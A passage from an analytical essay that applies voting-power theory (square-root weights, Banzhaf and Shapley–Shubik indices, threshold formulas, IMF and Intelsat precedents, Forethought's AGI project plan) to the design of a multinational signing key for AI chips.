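This is a good reason not to write today's alliances into a voting rule, but a weaker reason to assume that citizens vote independently. Even if we don't know whether Poles will favour a future proposal, we can expect their opinions to move together to some extent. Kurz and colleagues also ignore the politics of the day, yet get nearly proportional weights once countries differ enough. The evidence from elections points the same way.

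Grimmett calls the principles behind the Jagiellonian compromise "arguably fragile and unrealistic", but he offers no better weights and thinks the choice needs political judgement as well as mathematics. Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025), for example, derives weights from a model in which voters influence one another.

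### Does the argument reach a chip key?

Penrose's argument assumes that delegates vote as most of their citizens want. Leech and Aziz model national politics as a stylised plebiscite, which is already doubtful for EU ministers and would be much more doubtful for a chip key. China does not choose its national government in competitive elections, and even in democracies few people will base their vote on how much computation should trigger a safety check. If a government ignores its citizens' opinions on chip rules, extra votes for a large population would strengthen the government without giving its citizens any influence over its signature.

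The square root comes from the way citizens' votes partly cancel out in a national vote, and without such a vote there is no reason to use it. The argument that a government should have more votes because its decisions affect more people supports weights proportional to population instead.

Square-root weights would also penalise states that form a bloc, which Aarne and Petrie suggest smaller states might do. On Leech and Aziz's population figures, the 27 EU members would have 95,921 votes between them if each held its own share, but 22,203, or 77 per cent fewer, if the EU were a single holder. Penrose's reasoning supports the lower figure if the EU's position follows a majority of all its citizens, but European governments would probably prefer 27 separate shares.

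Sozański wrote in 2006 that the square-root rule suited a "United States of Europe" better than a union of states. A group of states sharing a chip signing key would resemble a federation of citizens even less than a union of states does.

### Other bases for weight

Votes could instead follow statehood, computing capacity or chip production. An invented example shows how much depends on this choice:

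| State | Population | Share of AI computing capacity | Share of AI chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 10% | 0% |
| B | 400 million | 70% | 10% |
| C | 100 million | 15% | 20% |
| D | 25 million | 5% | 70% |

If a new ruleset needs at least two-thirds of the votes, the swing probabilities are:

| State | Equal votes | Population | Square root of population | Computing capacity | Chip production |
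|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

State A has a veto under both population rules, B decides alone if votes follow computing capacity, and D decides alone if they follow production. The square root rule matters to D, which has no power if votes are proportional to population. For the other states, whether votes are based on population or chips matters far more than how steeply votes rise with population.

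Equal votes are simple, and they suit a body in which each government speaks for a single national interest. Beisbart and Bovens's result gives equal votes some support, at least for those who want every citizen to fare equally well. But under equal votes, a few small states with hardly any AI chips could combine to impose rules on everyone who uses the chips, or to block rules that everyone else wants.

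Population is the best basis for weights if the purpose is to protect people from dangerous AI, because everyone is exposed to the danger whether or not their country owns chips. But a state with many chips and few people would get little weight, and could decide to stay outside the agreement.

Computing capacity reflects who would bear most of the burden of new rules, and an agreement without the main owners of chips would achieve little. But weighting votes by capacity would give the most power to the states that the rules are supposed to restrain. If votes followed the current number of chips, states would also have a reason to buy more, and the holders would need a trusted count. The International Monetary Fund has a similar difficulty with economic weights, even though national economies change much more slowly than computing capacity can. Each member has an equal number of basic votes,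 plus more in proportion to its financial quota, but *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* notes that voting shares still differ substantially from those economic data would suggest.

Chip production gives a state real leverage, because factories put the public keys into the devices. A producing state that disliked the agreement could let its factories make chips without the keys. But producers also profit from sales, so they may prefer permissive rules, and their votes would become hard to justify if production moved elsewhere. It may be better to bind producers through the treaty's manufacturing obligations than to give them votes for making chips.

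Combining bases for voting power can limit the damage from any one of them. Suppose a decision requires at least three of the four states to sign, and the signers must hold at least two-thirds of computing capacity. B keeps its veto but needs two partners, so its swing probability falls from 1 to 1/2. The other three states' swing probabilities rise from 0 to 1/4 each. B might accept this because nobody could change the rules on its chips without its signature.

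## Can the threshold be set so that power matches weight?

A state with 10 per cent of the votes on a chip signing key can have much more or much less than 10 per cent of the power, depending on the threshold. Negotiators could close this gap by adjusting the weights or the threshold. The threshold is usually easier to adjust because it is a single number that applies to every state, whereas weights tend to follow population, money or an earlier bargain, and raising one state's share lowers another's.

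Weights can be slow to change, as they have been at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2010 its members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies. Every country except the United States ratified the reform, but it could not take effect without US approval, which Congress gave only in December 2015 (Montanino, 2015, *Here’s Why Congress’ Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important*). A later reform raises every member's quota, the financial contribution that determines most of its votes, by 50 per cent, which avoids the argument over shares. The governors adopted it in December 2023 (IMF, 2025, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*), but it was still waiting for Congress in April 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower*). Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods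 Institutions*, expect 2028 to bring the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They say the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

A threshold written into a treaty can be hard to change too. Amendments to the IMF's Articles must be accepted by three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The United States has more than 15 per cent of the votes, so it could block an amendment that lowered the threshold. States setting up a shared chip key have good reason to choose the threshold carefully at the start.

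### A formula for the threshold

If the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the threshold at which each holder's Banzhaf index comes closest to its weight is approximately:

*q* ≈ ½ × (1 + √Σ*w*ᵢ²)

Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, justify the formula with a normal approximation. If every holder decides by tossing a coin, the signers' combined weight has an average of ½ and a standard deviation, σ, of ½√Σ*w*ᵢ². If there are many holders and none is too large, the combined weight roughly follows a bell curve. The formula puts the threshold one standard deviation above the average.

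That point is special because of how a holder's chance of being critical depends on its weight. A holder with weight *w* is critical when the others' combined weight is at least *q* − *w* but less than *q*. This range is *w* wide, and its midpoint is *q* − ½ above the average of the others' combined weight, whatever *w* is. The holder's chance of being critical is the area under the others' bell curve across that range. If every holder faced the same curve, and the curve were straight there, the area would be exactly proportional to *w*.

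But each holder's curve leaves out its own coin toss, so the curve is slightly narrower for a large holder than for a small one. A narrower curve is higher in the middle and lower in the tails. Large holders therefore have more than their share of power when the threshold is near 50 per cent, and less when it is very high. One standard deviation above the average, narrowing the curve slightly does not change its height, and the curve is almost straight, so each holder's swing probability is about 0.48 × *w*/√Σ*w*ᵢ² and power is proportional to weight.

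*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* appears to print the formula without the square, which would always give a threshold of 100 per cent because the weights add up to 1. The study's result for the IMF, 60.91 per cent, fits the squared version.

For square-root weights, √Σ*w*ᵢ² is the square root of the union's total population divided by the sum of the states' square roots. For the 27-member EU, those two numbers are the 22,203 and 95,921 votes given in the previous section. The formula gives ½ × (1 + 22,203/95,921), or 61.6 per cent, which is the Jagiellonian threshold. Słomczyński and Życzkowski compare the formula with the best thresholds that a computer search found for square-root weights:

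| EU members | Formula | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| 25 | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| 27 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

Życzkowski and Słomczyński found the 62 per cent threshold in 2004, before they had the formula, by plotting the ratio of index to weight against the threshold for each member of the 25-state EU. The curves crossed at almost the same point. At that threshold, Germany had 10.37 per cent of the votes and an index of 10.36 per cent, and Malta had 0.72 per cent of both.

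The best threshold falls as a body gains members. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* reports that in simulations with random populations, it averaged 66.0 per cent for ten members and 61.4 per cent for 26. If a body lowers its threshold this way, its decisiveness stays near 16 per cent, the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation above the average. If a key's founders expect new members, they could write the formula into the agreement instead of a fixed number.

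This method works only for the Banzhaf index. Życzkowski and Słomczyński report that the Shapley–Shubik index has no such best threshold. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz 2018) cites a 1982 theorem by Abraham Neyman that Shapley–Shubik power approaches weight as the largest weight shrinks, at any threshold not near 0 or 100 per cent. States that expect to agree more often than if they voted by coin toss would therefore have less reason to adjust the threshold.

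### Power at the IMF

The IMF's highest body, the Board of Governors, has one governor for each of the fund's 191 members. Many decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need 70 or 85 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*.

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* calculates every member's Banzhaf index at each threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. The last column below, derived from these figures, gives each member's power to prevent, which is the share of winning coalitions that would fail without that member. At 85 per cent, the United States is critical in every winning coalition, so dividing another member's index by the American one gives that member's power to prevent.

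| Member | Share of votes | Index at 50% | Index at 85% | Power to prevent at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% | 100% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% | over 99% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% | over 99% |
| Italy | 3.02% | 2.78% | 2.81% | 97% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% | 94% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% | 89% |
| Australia | 1.33% | 1.23% | 1.92% | 66% |
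| Iceland | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.15% | 5% |

Under a simple-majority threshold, the United States has a much larger share of the power than of the votes, and the other large members have a smaller one. As the threshold rises, the United States' index falls steadily, while the indices of middle-sized members rise and fall twice.

The sum of the absolute differences between the indices and weights is smallest at a threshold of 59 per cent. The Euclidean distance, which squares the differences before adding them and so emphasises the largest, is smallest at 58 per cent. A tiny member whose power is half its weight barely affects either measure, so the study also calculates the largest ratio between any member's power and weight. That ratio is lowest at 58 per cent, where no member's power and weight differ by more than 2.7 per cent and the United States has an index of 16.93 per cent.

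About a quarter of all coalitions can win at these thresholds (26.16 per cent at 58 and 23.28 per cent at 59). The formula gives 60.91 per cent, which is two or three points too high. Słomczyński and Życzkowski warn that their approximation needs the largest weight to be far below √Σ*w*ᵢ². In the IMF, the largest weight is the United States' 0.165, which is not far below the square root of about 0.22.

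### Equal indices and an unequal veto

At a threshold of 85 per cent, the United States and Japan have the same index to two decimal places. Yet a veto requires more than 15 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has that many, with 16.49 per cent to Japan's 6.14. Blocking a decision without the United States takes at least three members, such as Japan, China and Italy, which together hold 15.24 per cent.

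The index hides this difference because coin tosses almost never produce such high support, which is also why it barely reflected Victor's veto in Ontario County. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) gives an upper limit on decisiveness, which works out at 0.6 per cent for the IMF at this threshold. Most of the coalitions that do win have few votes to spare, so losing any large member would defeat them. Japan's power to prevent is therefore over 99 per cent, even though it cannot block anything alone.

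Diplomats usually gather broad support before a vote, so Japan's refusal would rarely matter in practice, while an American refusal always would. The Shapley–Shubik index reflects this better than the Banzhaf index because it gives more weight to nearly unanimous coalitions. If the other 190 members were all very small, the United States would be pivotal in about 18 per cent of signing orders at this threshold, six times its Banzhaf index.

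An 85 per cent threshold gives the United States a veto, even though it cuts American power on the Banzhaf index to Japan's level. The veto would disappear if the threshold fell to 83 per cent, and at 58 per cent the United States would need at least five partners to block a decision. The threshold that best matches power to weight would therefore take away what the United States probably values most, and the United States can refuse to amend the treaty. Designers of a chip key would face the same objection from any major state that expected a veto.

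### Why the formula can fail for a small key

With fixed weights, a holder's power depends on the threshold in a way that Boratyn and colleagues call "highly erratic". They smooth out the jumps by averaging over all possible divisions of the votes, each equally likely. Their probabilities for the possible rules give these average Banzhaf indices for three holders:

| Threshold | Largest holder | Second | Smallest |
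|---|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| two-thirds | 70.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 34.0% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| *Average share of votes* | *61.1%* | *27.8%* | *11.1%* |

As the threshold rises, the largest holder steadily loses power. The second-largest gains power until the threshold reaches about 87 per cent, then loses some. The smallest has less power than weight until the threshold reaches about 85 per cent. No threshold makes power equal weight on average for all three holders, because this happens at about 74 per cent for the largest and about 70 per cent for the second-largest. In simulations with up to nine holders, Boratyn and colleagues also found that the largest holder's average power only falls as the threshold rises, while the third-largest's changes direction twice.

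These averages are a poor guide to how a particular key divides power. With two holders and a threshold of 75 per cent, the larger holder has on average three-quarters of the votes and three-quarters of the power. But in any actual key with two holders, either the larger holder decides alone and has all the power, or both have a veto and each has half.

Three holders can divide Banzhaf power in only four ways when the threshold is above half. There are 62 possible rules for five holders and 566 for six, if we ignore which state is which. Kurz notes that a small body therefore cannot achieve some distributions of power. For the first section's key, with five, four and one votes, the formula gives a threshold of 82.4 per cent, so a decision would need nine of the ten votes. Both indices are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. This threshold matches power to weight as closely as any other, measured by the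 sum of absolute differences, but it leaves the smallest state with no power.

The six-state key with 27, 25, 18, 12, 10 and 8 votes shows how far the formula can miss. It gives 72.3 per cent, or 73 votes in practice. Checking every threshold above half gives a different answer:

| Votes needed | Sum of differences between index and weight (percentage points) | Veto holder |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.6 | none |
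| 61 | 5.1 | none |
| 62 | 6.6 | none |
| 73 | 9.5 | none |
| 74 | 8.4 | state with 27 |
| 75 | 12.7 | state with 27 |

Power matches weight best at a threshold of 61 votes, 12 below the formula's answer, and lowering the threshold to 60 nearly doubles the mismatch. Six holders form only 64 coalitions, too few for the coalitions' weights to follow a smooth bell curve. The formula comes closer at the IMF, even though one member is very large, because many small members fill the gaps between the large ones. As at the IMF, a good match doesn't indicate whether any state has a veto. Raising the threshold from 73 to 74 votes improves the match but gives the largest state a veto.

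Small differences in weight can make states' power very unequal, even if the founders mean the states to be equal. In *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) gave each vote to a randomly chosen holder, so all holders had nearly the same weight. At most thresholds, they also had the same Shapley–Shubik index. But when the threshold was close to a small multiple of the average weight, the weakest holder's index could fall to about half the strongest's.

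With a shared chip key, this could happen if five states had 21, 20, 20, 20 and 19 votes. At any threshold from 62 to 79, any four states can pass a rule, so all five have equal power. At 80, the state with 21 votes gets a veto. At 81, the four larger states all have vetoes and the state with 19 votes is powerless. A treaty that required "four-fifths of the votes" would therefore give one state a veto because of a single extra vote. A threshold of 70 would keep the five states' power equal, even if their weights later shifted by a vote or two.

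## Who becomes pivotal under candidate thresholds for an AI chip key?

States that set up a shared chip key would probably start from familiar thresholds, such as two-thirds, three-quarters or the IMF's 85 per cent. Which states become pivotal under each threshold depends on how the votes are divided. The examples below use invented weights, the voting shares in a published plan for an international AI project, and the populations of India, China, the EU, the United States and Japan. Nobody has published power indices for any of these examples, so all the power figures here come from counting coalitions.

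### Five holders and a two-thirds threshold

Suppose five holders share 100 votes. A has 40, B has 25, C has 20, D has ten and E has five. A two-thirds threshold means that a new ruleset needs at least 67 votes. Nine of the 32 possible coalitions have that many:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+E | 70 | A, B and E |
| A+C+D | 70 | A, C and D |
| A+B+D | 75 | A, B and D |
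| A+C+D+E | 75 | A, C and D |
| A+B+D+E | 80 | A and B |
| A+B+C | 85 | A, B and C |
| A+B+C+E | 90 | A and B |
| A+B+C+D | 95 | A |
| A+B+C+D+E | 100 | A |

A has a veto, because the other four together have only 60 votes. A has nine swings, B has five, C and D have three each, and E has one. Dividing by the total of 21 gives Banzhaf indices of 42.9 per cent for A, 23.8 for B, 14.3 each for C and D, and 4.8 for E. Dividing by 16 instead gives the swing probabilities, which range from 9/16 for A to 1/16 for E.

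C has twice as many votes as D but no more power. Once A has signed, the other holders must supply 27 votes. B can do this with the help of any other holder. If B refuses, C and D must both sign, so D's 10 votes are as necessary as C's 20.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, a swing counts for 12/60 if none or all four of the other holders have already signed, 3/60 if one or three have, and 2/60 if two have. E is critical only in A+B+E, where two others have already signed, so its index is 2/60. A is critical in four coalitions of three members (8/60), four of four members (12/60) and the coalition of all five (12/60), so its index is 32/60, or 53.3 per cent. B has 12/60, and C and D have 7/60 each.

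A scores ten points higher on the Shapley–Shubik index than on the Banzhaf index. When all five holders sign, only A could have stopped the ruleset by refusing, and that case accounts for more than a third of A's Shapley–Shubik score.

### From a simple majority to unanimity

All the weights are multiples of five, so every threshold from 51 to 55 votes has the same winning coalitions, as does every threshold from 56 to 60, and so on. That leaves ten different rules:

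| Votes needed | Swings (A, B, C, D, E) | Shapley–Shubik index in sixtieths (A, B, C, D, E) | Winning coalitions, out of 32 | Veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | 11, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 27, 12, 12, 7, 2 | 15 | none |
| 56–60 | 11, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 28, 13, 13, 3, 3 | 13 | none |
| 61–65 | 11, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 37, 12, 7, 2, 2 | 11 | A |
| 66–70 | 9, 5, 3, 3, 1 | 32, 12, 7, 7, 2 | 9 | A |
| 71–75 | 7, 5, 3, 3, 1 | 28, 13, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | A |
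| 76–80 | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 23, 23, 8, 3, 3 | 5 | A, B |
| 81–85 | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 0, 0 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 86–90 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 18, 18, 18, 3, 3 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 91–95 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 0 | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 96–100 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 | all |

A gains a veto when the threshold reaches 61 votes, because the others have only 60. B gains one at 76, C at 81, D at 91 and E at 96. Many round thresholds are therefore one vote short of giving somebody a veto. If a treaty required "more than" rather than "at least" three-quarters of the votes, B could block every new ruleset. The same change of wording at 60, 80, 90 and 95 per cent would give a veto to A, C, D and E respectively.

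D and E lose all their power when the threshold reaches 81 votes. A, B and C must then all sign, and their 85 votes are enough without anyone else. At 86 votes the three also need either D or E, so both regain some power. Their power is equal because E's five votes fill the gap as well as D's ten. At 91 votes only D can fill it, so D gains a veto and E is powerless again until the threshold reaches 96.

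D's power varies least predictably with the threshold. Its swing probability is 3/16 at a threshold of 55, 1/16 at 60, 3/16 at 70 and 75, 1/16 at 80 and zero at 85. If D's negotiators accepted a change from "three-quarters" to "four-fifths" as a minor concession, D would lose two-thirds of its power.

### Which threshold would each holder want?

A simple majority gives every holder at least as many swings as any higher threshold. If states cared only about their swing probability, all five could agree on a simple majority.

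The bargaining would change if the states cared more about blocking, as the history of the EU Council suggests they would. A would want a threshold of 61 votes, where it would have a veto, still have 11 swings, and reach its highest Shapley–Shubik index, 61.7 per cent. Raising the threshold to 67 would not strengthen A's veto and would make it harder for A to pass its own rules. B would have a reason to insist on 76 votes, C on 81, D on 91 and E on 96.

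C's preferred threshold would be the worst possible outcome for D and E. They might do better to resist it and support B's demand for 76 votes, which leaves each of them with one swing. If the five states compromised by granting every request for a veto, only one of the 32 possible coalitions could change the rules, compared with 11 at A's preferred threshold.

The formula for matching power to weight gives a threshold of 76.2 per cent for these holders, or 77 votes. At that threshold, the differences between the holders' Banzhaf indices and their weights add up to 20 percentage points. At a simple majority they add up to 12 points, the smallest total for any threshold above half.

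### A separate threshold for extensions

Chips whose rules expire also need a threshold for extending the current rules when talks on new ones fail. Aarne and Petrie give a majority of approvers as one option. With these five holders, requiring more than half the votes could cause a deadlock, because A and D have 50 votes between them and B, C and E have the other 50. If the two sides disagreed about an extension, neither could sign one, and the chips would eventually lock.

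A threshold of exactly 50 votes would let either side extend the rules. The same threshold would be a mistake for new rulesets, because rival groups could sign two different ones at the same time. Extensions don't have that problem, since there is only one current ruleset to extend.

An even lower threshold for extensions may be better. Suppose new rulesets need 67 of 100 votes and extensions need 34. Any group that can block an extension then holds at least 67 votes, which is enough to pass any ruleset it wants. No group could therefore lock the chips to gain leverage over new rules it lacked the votes to pass. And if holders with 67 votes adopt a new ruleset, the others have at most 33 votes and cannot extend the old rules by themselves. If new rulesets need *q* of *W* votes, the extension threshold with both properties is *W* − *q* + 1.

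Each holder has the same number of swings whether the threshold is 34 votes or 67, but the threshold changes what A can do. A can block any new ruleset, which needs 67 votes, but can't pass one alone. If an extension needed only 34 votes, A could grant it alone but couldn't stop the others from granting one.

A could still secretly sign an extension alone at a threshold of 34, but would need at least one accomplice at 51. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. They also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so the approver could not secretly sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research. Until such a mechanism exists, the choice between 34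 and 51 votes depends on whether the holders fear deadlock more than cheating.

### The voting shares in Forethought's plan

The closest published numbers are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes voting shares and thresholds for an organisation that would build AGI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Because the organisation would build AGI rather than control a chip key, the plan is only a stand-in. Forethought describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

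The plan has nine founding members. They are the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that are essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes follow equity:

| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
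| Reserved for countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Companies and individuals can own equity but cannot vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States makes them alone and no other member has any power over them. Forethought openly accepts this, arguing that the plan would otherwise be infeasible and decisions would be slower. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

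Suppose the project has just begun and only the founders hold votes. The United States has 52 of the 67 percentage points with voting rights, or 77.6 per cent of the votes. This meets the two-thirds requirement alone, but the United States still needs five other founders to meet the second condition. The other eight founders cannot act without the United States because they have only 22.4 per cent of the votes.

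The United States is critical whenever at least five of the eight others sign. There are 56 ways to choose five of them, 28 to choose six, eight to choose seven and one to choose all eight, which makes 93 swings out of a possible 256. Each other founder is critical when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven sign, which gives it 35 swings. All nine founders together have 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 swings.

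| | Share of votes | Swing probability | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.6% | 93/256 (36.3%) | 93/373 (24.9%) | 4/9 (44.4%) |
| Each other founder | 2.8% if shared equally | 35/256 (13.7%) | 35/373 (9.4%) | 5/72 (6.9%) |

The Shapley–Shubik figures depend on the position in which the United States signs. If it signs sixth or later, at least five others have already signed, so it is pivotal. This covers four of the nine positions, giving the United States an index of 4/9. Otherwise the fifth of the other founders to sign is pivotal, and the eight share the remaining 5/9 equally.

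The United States has 2.7 times the power of another founder by the Banzhaf index and 6.4 times by the Shapley–Shubik index. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, the Shapley–Shubik index is usually too low for a large member among many small ones, but here it is the higher of the two. The founders' condition counts countries equally, so the American votes only provide a veto, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives vetoes a lot of weight. If the allies usually agreed with one another, the higher figure would be more accurate.

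Neither index shows which groups could block a major decision that the United States supports. Any four of the other founders can, because a major decision needs six founders and only five would remain. The four chip-supply countries could do this, and so could the four Five Eyes partners of the United States. The Five Eyes countries could not pass a major decision by themselves, because there are only five of them.

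### How the wording changes American power

Small differences in the text would change these results completely. The table still assumes that only the founders hold votes.

| Wording of the rule | Who must agree | Swing probability of the United States | Swing probability of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | the United States alone | 1 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | the United States and any five others | 93/256 | 35/256 |
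| Two-thirds of all equity and six founders | all nine founders | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' condition | the United States alone | 1 | 0 |

Requiring two-thirds of all equity would count the unsold and reserved shares as votes against a proposal. The founders hold 67 per cent of the equity, only a third of a percentage point more than they need. Every founder would therefore have a veto, unless their share was tiny, and the requirement for six founders would have no effect.

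The last row matters most because it matches the plan's own draft treaty. The summary of the plan in Forethought includes the founders' condition and describes it as a meaningful constraint on American power, but the draft treaty at the end requires only a two-thirds vote share for major decisions. A negotiator who compared only the thresholds would find two-thirds in both and might not notice that the draft gives the United States sole control. The draft also counts treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States could change the rules too.

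The United States could keep control even if outsiders bought the remaining equity. With 52 per cent of all equity, it can reach two-thirds alone as long as no more than 78 per cent carries votes. Suppose that the countries in good standing can vote with their reserved 10 per cent and that companies, which cannot vote, buy the entire open 23 per cent. The United States then has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would need a partner if other countries bought more than one percentage point of the open equity.

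The founders' condition can leave a country that joins later with no power over major decisions. Forethought encourages China to join as a non-founding member. Suppose that China eventually buys all the open equity, that the reserved equity carries no votes, and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares. China then has 23 of 90 votes, or 25.6 per cent. A major decision needs 60 votes and the support of six founders. No coalition can win without the United States, and the United States and any five other founders have 61.4 votes, which is enough without China. China is therefore never pivotal, and its score on both indices is zero.

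Without the founders' condition, as in the draft treaty, the United States would need eight more votes, which it could get from China or from any five of the smaller founders. China's swing probability would be 163/512 (about 32 per cent), and each smaller founder's would be 35/512 (about 7 per cent). The clause that protects the founders from the United States thus also prevents China's votes from ever changing the outcome. States invited to share a chip key as latecomers should check whether any condition counts only the original members.

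### A key that six of nine can use

Forethought's plan also includes a cryptographic key, but for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, rather than for chips. The project would encrypt the weights of its models and distribute parts among the founders. If technically feasible, decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This is meant to prevent the United States from taking the models for itself.

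The founders have equal power over this key. Each is critical when exactly five of the other eight agree, so its swing probability is 56/256, or 21.9 per cent. The United States has much less power here than over major decisions, and everyone else has more. Six other founders could decrypt a model without American consent, although they could not authorise its deployment. The United States would probably ask for decryption to require its agreement too. Five other founders would still have to agree, so the allies would keep the protection the key was meant to give them.

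An agreement on AI chips could contain the same mismatch. If the treaty gave a state a veto over new rulesets but the chips accepted any six of nine signatures, the state would have the right to block updates but no way to do so.

### Intelsat's sixty-day rule

Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global satellite communications network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, including contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days.

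Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent of the votes between them, which left 31.4 per cent for the European members. During the first 60 days, the United States needed some European votes to pass a decision. If the Europeans voted together, they had a veto, and the other three allies were powerless. After 60 days, the United States could pass a decision with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan instead, so the Europeans could delay it but not stop it by themselves.

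This wording is more robust than a threshold of two-thirds of all votes because it requires support in addition to the largest member's own votes, so that member still needs allies if its share grows to 70 or 80 per cent. If Forethought's founders adopted the Intelsat rule, with equal shares for the eight smaller members, the United States would need another 12.5 per cent of the votes from members that hold 2.8 per cent each. It would therefore need five allies, the same number that the founders' condition requires. After 60 days, it would need four.

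A time limit like Intelsat's could also suit a chip key. If rules expired after three months, a lower threshold could take effect after 60 days and leave another month to collect signatures. But a state that expected to win under the lower threshold would have little reason to compromise before then. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, which is mildly reassuring, although they were mostly American allies. The United States also accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes in the permanent agreements of 1973, which suggests that a dominant state may agree to give up some control later in exchange for a quick start.

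### Square-root weights for five large populations

An agreement based on population would favour different states. Suppose India, China, the EU (acting as a single holder), the United States and Japan share a chip key, and each has votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

India has about 1,477 million people, according to Worldometer's *Most populous countries*. China had 1,405 million at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. The EU had about 452 million in January 2026, according to Eurostat figures in Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates 343 million for the United States, and Jiji Press' *Japan's Population Drops by Record 3.09 M* (2026) reports a preliminary census count of 123 million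 for Japan.

The formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 74.31 per cent. The table compares it with two simpler thresholds:

| | Share of votes | Swing probability at two-thirds | Swing probability at 74.31% | Swing probability at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 30.3% | 7/16 | 6/16 | 5/16 |
| China | 29.6% | 7/16 | 6/16 | 5/16 |
| EU | 16.8% | 3/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| United States | 14.6% | 3/16 | 2/16 | 1/16 |
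| Japan | 8.8% | 3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| *Winning coalitions, out of 32* | | *9* | *6* | *5* |

At a threshold of 74.31 per cent, any party with more than 25.69 per cent of the votes can veto a ruleset. India and China each have that many. The EU and the United States can block a ruleset together, but neither can do so alone or with only Japan. A ruleset therefore passes if India, China and at least one of the EU and the United States sign, and fails otherwise, so Japan's signature never affects the result.

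Japan's position depends on a margin of only 0.17 percentage points, the amount by which the combined votes of India, China and the United States (74.48 per cent) exceed the threshold. If negotiators rounded the threshold up to 75 per cent, these three would need the EU or Japan to reach it. Japan and the EU would each gain a swing, and the United States would lose half of its power. India, China and the EU together would still have enough votes, so the EU would become three times as powerful as the United States despite having only slightly more votes.

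The three-member coalition still exceeds the threshold with Worldometer's population estimates, which are higher for China and the United States and slightly lower for Japan. It has 74.55 per cent of the votes, and the threshold stays at 74.31. The United States' population would have to fall to about 320 million for the coalition to lose, if the other populations stayed the same and the threshold followed the formula.

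The coalition would also lose if the EU grew by 14 million people, to about 466 million, which could happen if it admitted new members. Japan would then gain power because of an EU decision unrelated to chips. An agreement could avoid such surprises by fixing the weights and the threshold for several years at a time and checking before each revision whether any coalition was close to the threshold.

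The threshold that was supposed to match power to weight also fails to give citizens equal influence, which is the purpose of square-root weights. Under Penrose's assumptions, an Indian citizen would have about 45 per cent more influence than an American, and a Japanese citizen would have none. The differences between the holders' Banzhaf indices and their weights add up to 30 percentage points, more than at any other threshold between 50 and 85 per cent.

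An ordinary two-thirds threshold works much better here. The differences add up to about 11 points, and every holder has some power, but none has a veto. India and China can pass a ruleset with any third holder, and so can any four holders. The three smaller holders have equal power, so Japan does particularly well for its size.

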